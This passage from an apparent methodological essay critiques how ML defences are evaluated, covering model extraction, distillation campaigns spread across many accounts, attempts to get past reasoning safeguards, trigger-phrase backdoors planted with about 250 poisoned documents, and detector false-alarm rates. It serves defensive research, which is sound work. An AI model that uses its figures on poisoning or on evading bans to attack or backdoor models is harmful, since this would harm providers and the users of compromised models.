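Other papers still draw strong conclusions from averages. *DIME* (2026) tested five attacks on an image generator trained with DP-SGD, and all five did little better than chance at ε = 1, 4 and 10. The paper calls DP-SGD a complete defence. The result is encouraging, but it pools results across 1,000 images, and the guarantee at ε = 10 is too weak to rule out that a few of them are badly exposed.

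### What the student could do without the teacher

Extraction results need a reference point of their own, the score N that the student would reach without the teacher. If U is the student's score after training on undefended answers and D its score after training on defended ones, then

**share of the gain removed = (U − D) / (U − N)**

Suppose a defence lowers a student's accuracy from 60 to 57 per cent. The defence removed 30 per cent of the attacker's gain if the student would have scored 50 per cent without the teacher, and 75 per cent of it if the student would have scored 56. Most papers would report both cases as a loss of three percentage points.

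Liu and colleagues compare six attacks but don't report N, the student model's score before the attack. On GSM8K, five of the six students scored between 84 and 86 per cent, which may be what the model could score already. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a student trained with an attack called GAD scored 35 per cent, while the Model Leeching student scored 63. Without N, we can't tell whether GAD taught the student little or damaged knowledge it already had.

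N should be the score of the best model the attacker could train without the teacher at about the same cost, which isn't always the untouched student. A company that couldn't copy a model would still train its own on public data, or with reinforcement learning, as Javaheri and colleagues did for one of their control groups. When the teacher raises the student's score by only a point or so, U − N is close to the measurement error and the ratio means little, so evaluators should publish all three scores alongside it.

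The attacks rank differently on capability and fidelity in this benchmark, and the two measures also diverge as the query budget grows. At 10,000 queries, students trained with SeqKD had kept their capability but lost much of their fidelity. A provider should care more about capability if it is worried about a rival product, and more about fidelity if it is worried that a thief will use the copy to prepare attacks on the original, a use that Zhao and colleagues also describe.

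### Attempts, accounts and documents

OpenAI reported that 0.2 per cent of attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request got past its new safeguards. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 of them has about an 86 per cent chance of at least one success.

Attempts often aren't independent. Repeating a request that always fails achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each reply may have a better than 86 per cent chance of success, while one who gets banned early will have a lower chance. If each failed attempt carries a 5 per cent risk of losing the account, an attacker with one account has just under a 4 per cent chance of succeeding before the ban. With 100 accounts, the chance rises to about 98 per cent, and the campaigns that Anthropic described in February used about 24,000 accounts.

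The value of one success depends on the attack. Someone who wants a single confidential document needs to succeed only once, so a success rate of 0.2 per cent may be far too high. A distiller needs many thousands of examples of reasoning. At 0.2 per cent, each example takes 500 attempts on average, and a training set of 100,000 takes 50 million. For extraction, the expected number of attempts per usable example (or their cost) is more informative than the chance of at least one success.

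Backdoor research has a similar problem with the poisoning rate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

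For the largest models, those documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. A test at the usual poisoning rate of 1 per cent would have used about 6,000 times as much poisoned text. For an attacker who plants pages on the web, the effort depends on the number of pages. Reporting a percentage makes the attack seem harder as training sets grow, when it may not be.

If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as data sets grow, defence could also become harder, because the poison is a smaller share of the data and, as NIST notes, a small share is harder to clean out. Levine and Feizi's voting certificate usefully counts examples, but it would need more than 500 separately trained models to cover 250 inserted documents. The 2025 experiment used a harmless backdoor, and the same number of documents may not be enough for more complex behaviour or much larger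 models. Evaluators could report both the count and the percentage with no extra work.

### When most alarms are false

The share of a detector's alarms that are false depends on how common attacks are, as well as on its false-positive rate. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of extraction requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest ones, on a service where one request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt. Out of a million requests, 100 are extraction attempts, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 honest requests, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged requests are extraction attempts.

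If one request in 100 were an attack, about 90 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 99.9 per cent in a laboratory test where half of the requests are attacks. Evaluators should therefore also calculate the share of alarms that would be correct at a realistic frequency of attacks.

A provider can do much better by judging whole accounts. An honest customer who sends 700 requests would trigger 0.7 false alarms on average, while a distiller sending the same number would trigger about 630. Requiring ten alarms before a ban would spare almost every honest customer if false alarms were independent, but they probably aren't, since a customer whose ordinary work resembles extraction will trigger the detector repeatedly. This rule also won't catch attackers who spread their requests thinly across accounts, like those in the July campaign against OpenAI.

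Falsely accusing a model's developer is more serious than raising a false alarm about a request. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) points out that an accuser needs to show a low false-positive rate, which is hard to estimate outside the laboratory because it requires similar models that certainly did not train on the data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines whether a developer can refute such an accusation. For 87.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, the developer could produce evidence that training without the image might have produced an equivalent model. The figure was 95.7 per cent against LiRA and another attack designed for low false-positive rates.

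One of the exceptions in the 2024 paper is a random canary, a code that a publisher picks at random from 1,000 possible codes and puts on a web page. If a model never trained on that page, the chosen code has a one in 1,000 chance of being the one the model predicts best. Providers could calibrate their provenance signals in the same way, by testing a suspect student model against the real key and 999 unused ones. This would probably have revealed the radioactivity detector's false alarm in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, because the unused keys should have produced extreme results too.

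These calculations assume an honest accuser. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024), Jian Liu, Rui Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind the benchmark) dropped that assumption. In the schemes they studied, an owner proves theft by showing that a suspect model gives the same unusual answers as the owner's model on certain inputs. A dishonest accuser can choose adversarial examples as inputs. These often fool unrelated models, so a model that was not stolen may give the same answers. The false claims succeeded against the schemes they tested and against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

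A false-positive rate measured on innocent models with honestly chosen inputs is an average. The worst case is the rate a dishonest accuser can achieve. Making accusers register their evidence in advance wouldn't solve this, because adversarial examples can also work on models that don't exist yet. It would be safer for an independent party to draw the key or the test inputs at random.

### Costs to ordinary users, and the case for one score

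A defence can burden customers with worse answers, delays, higher prices and mistaken refusals. Averages can also hide these effects. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of honest requests, all within the 1 per cent that look most like extraction, it blocks one in ten requests in that group. Those affected might include teachers who ask for detailed grading explanations.

Protection and accuracy also need to be measured at the same setting of the defence. In Aerni and colleagues' results, raising the accuracy of DP-SGD from 88.3 to 91.1 per cent increased the share of recognised canaries from 2.7 to 9.5 per cent. Raising accuracy by another 0.7 points increased that share to 63.2 per cent. A paper could make DP-SGD look excellent or nearly useless by choosing which of these settings to report, so reporting the whole curve is less misleading than reporting any single point.

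Still, a single score is useful for several reasons. A company choosing a defence can't easily weigh a dozen curves, and a researcher with a dozen measures can emphasise whichever came out best. A shared score also makes papers comparable, as the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent has done for membership inference. Adopting that score also moved the field away from a worse measure.

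A score that combines a defence's protection with its drawbacks has to give a weight to each. Suppose defence A removes 60 per cent of a thief's gain and lowers customers' accuracy by 8 points, while defence B removes 30 per cent and lowers it by 1 point. B is better for a provider that would give up more than about 4.3 percentage points of protection to save one point of accuracy, and A is better for one that wouldn't. Whoever designs a combined score makes this choice for everyone, usually without saying so. Combining different families of defences, which Liu and colleagues avoid, is even harder to justify.

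A single score is defensible for one narrow claim if the evaluator chooses it before the experiment and fixes how much the defence may reduce performance. For output perturbation, the score could be the largest share of the teacher's benefit that any tested attacker kept when the defence was set so that customers lost no more than 2 per cent of their accuracy. The evaluator should report the underlying scores beside it so that a provider with a different limit can recalculate it.
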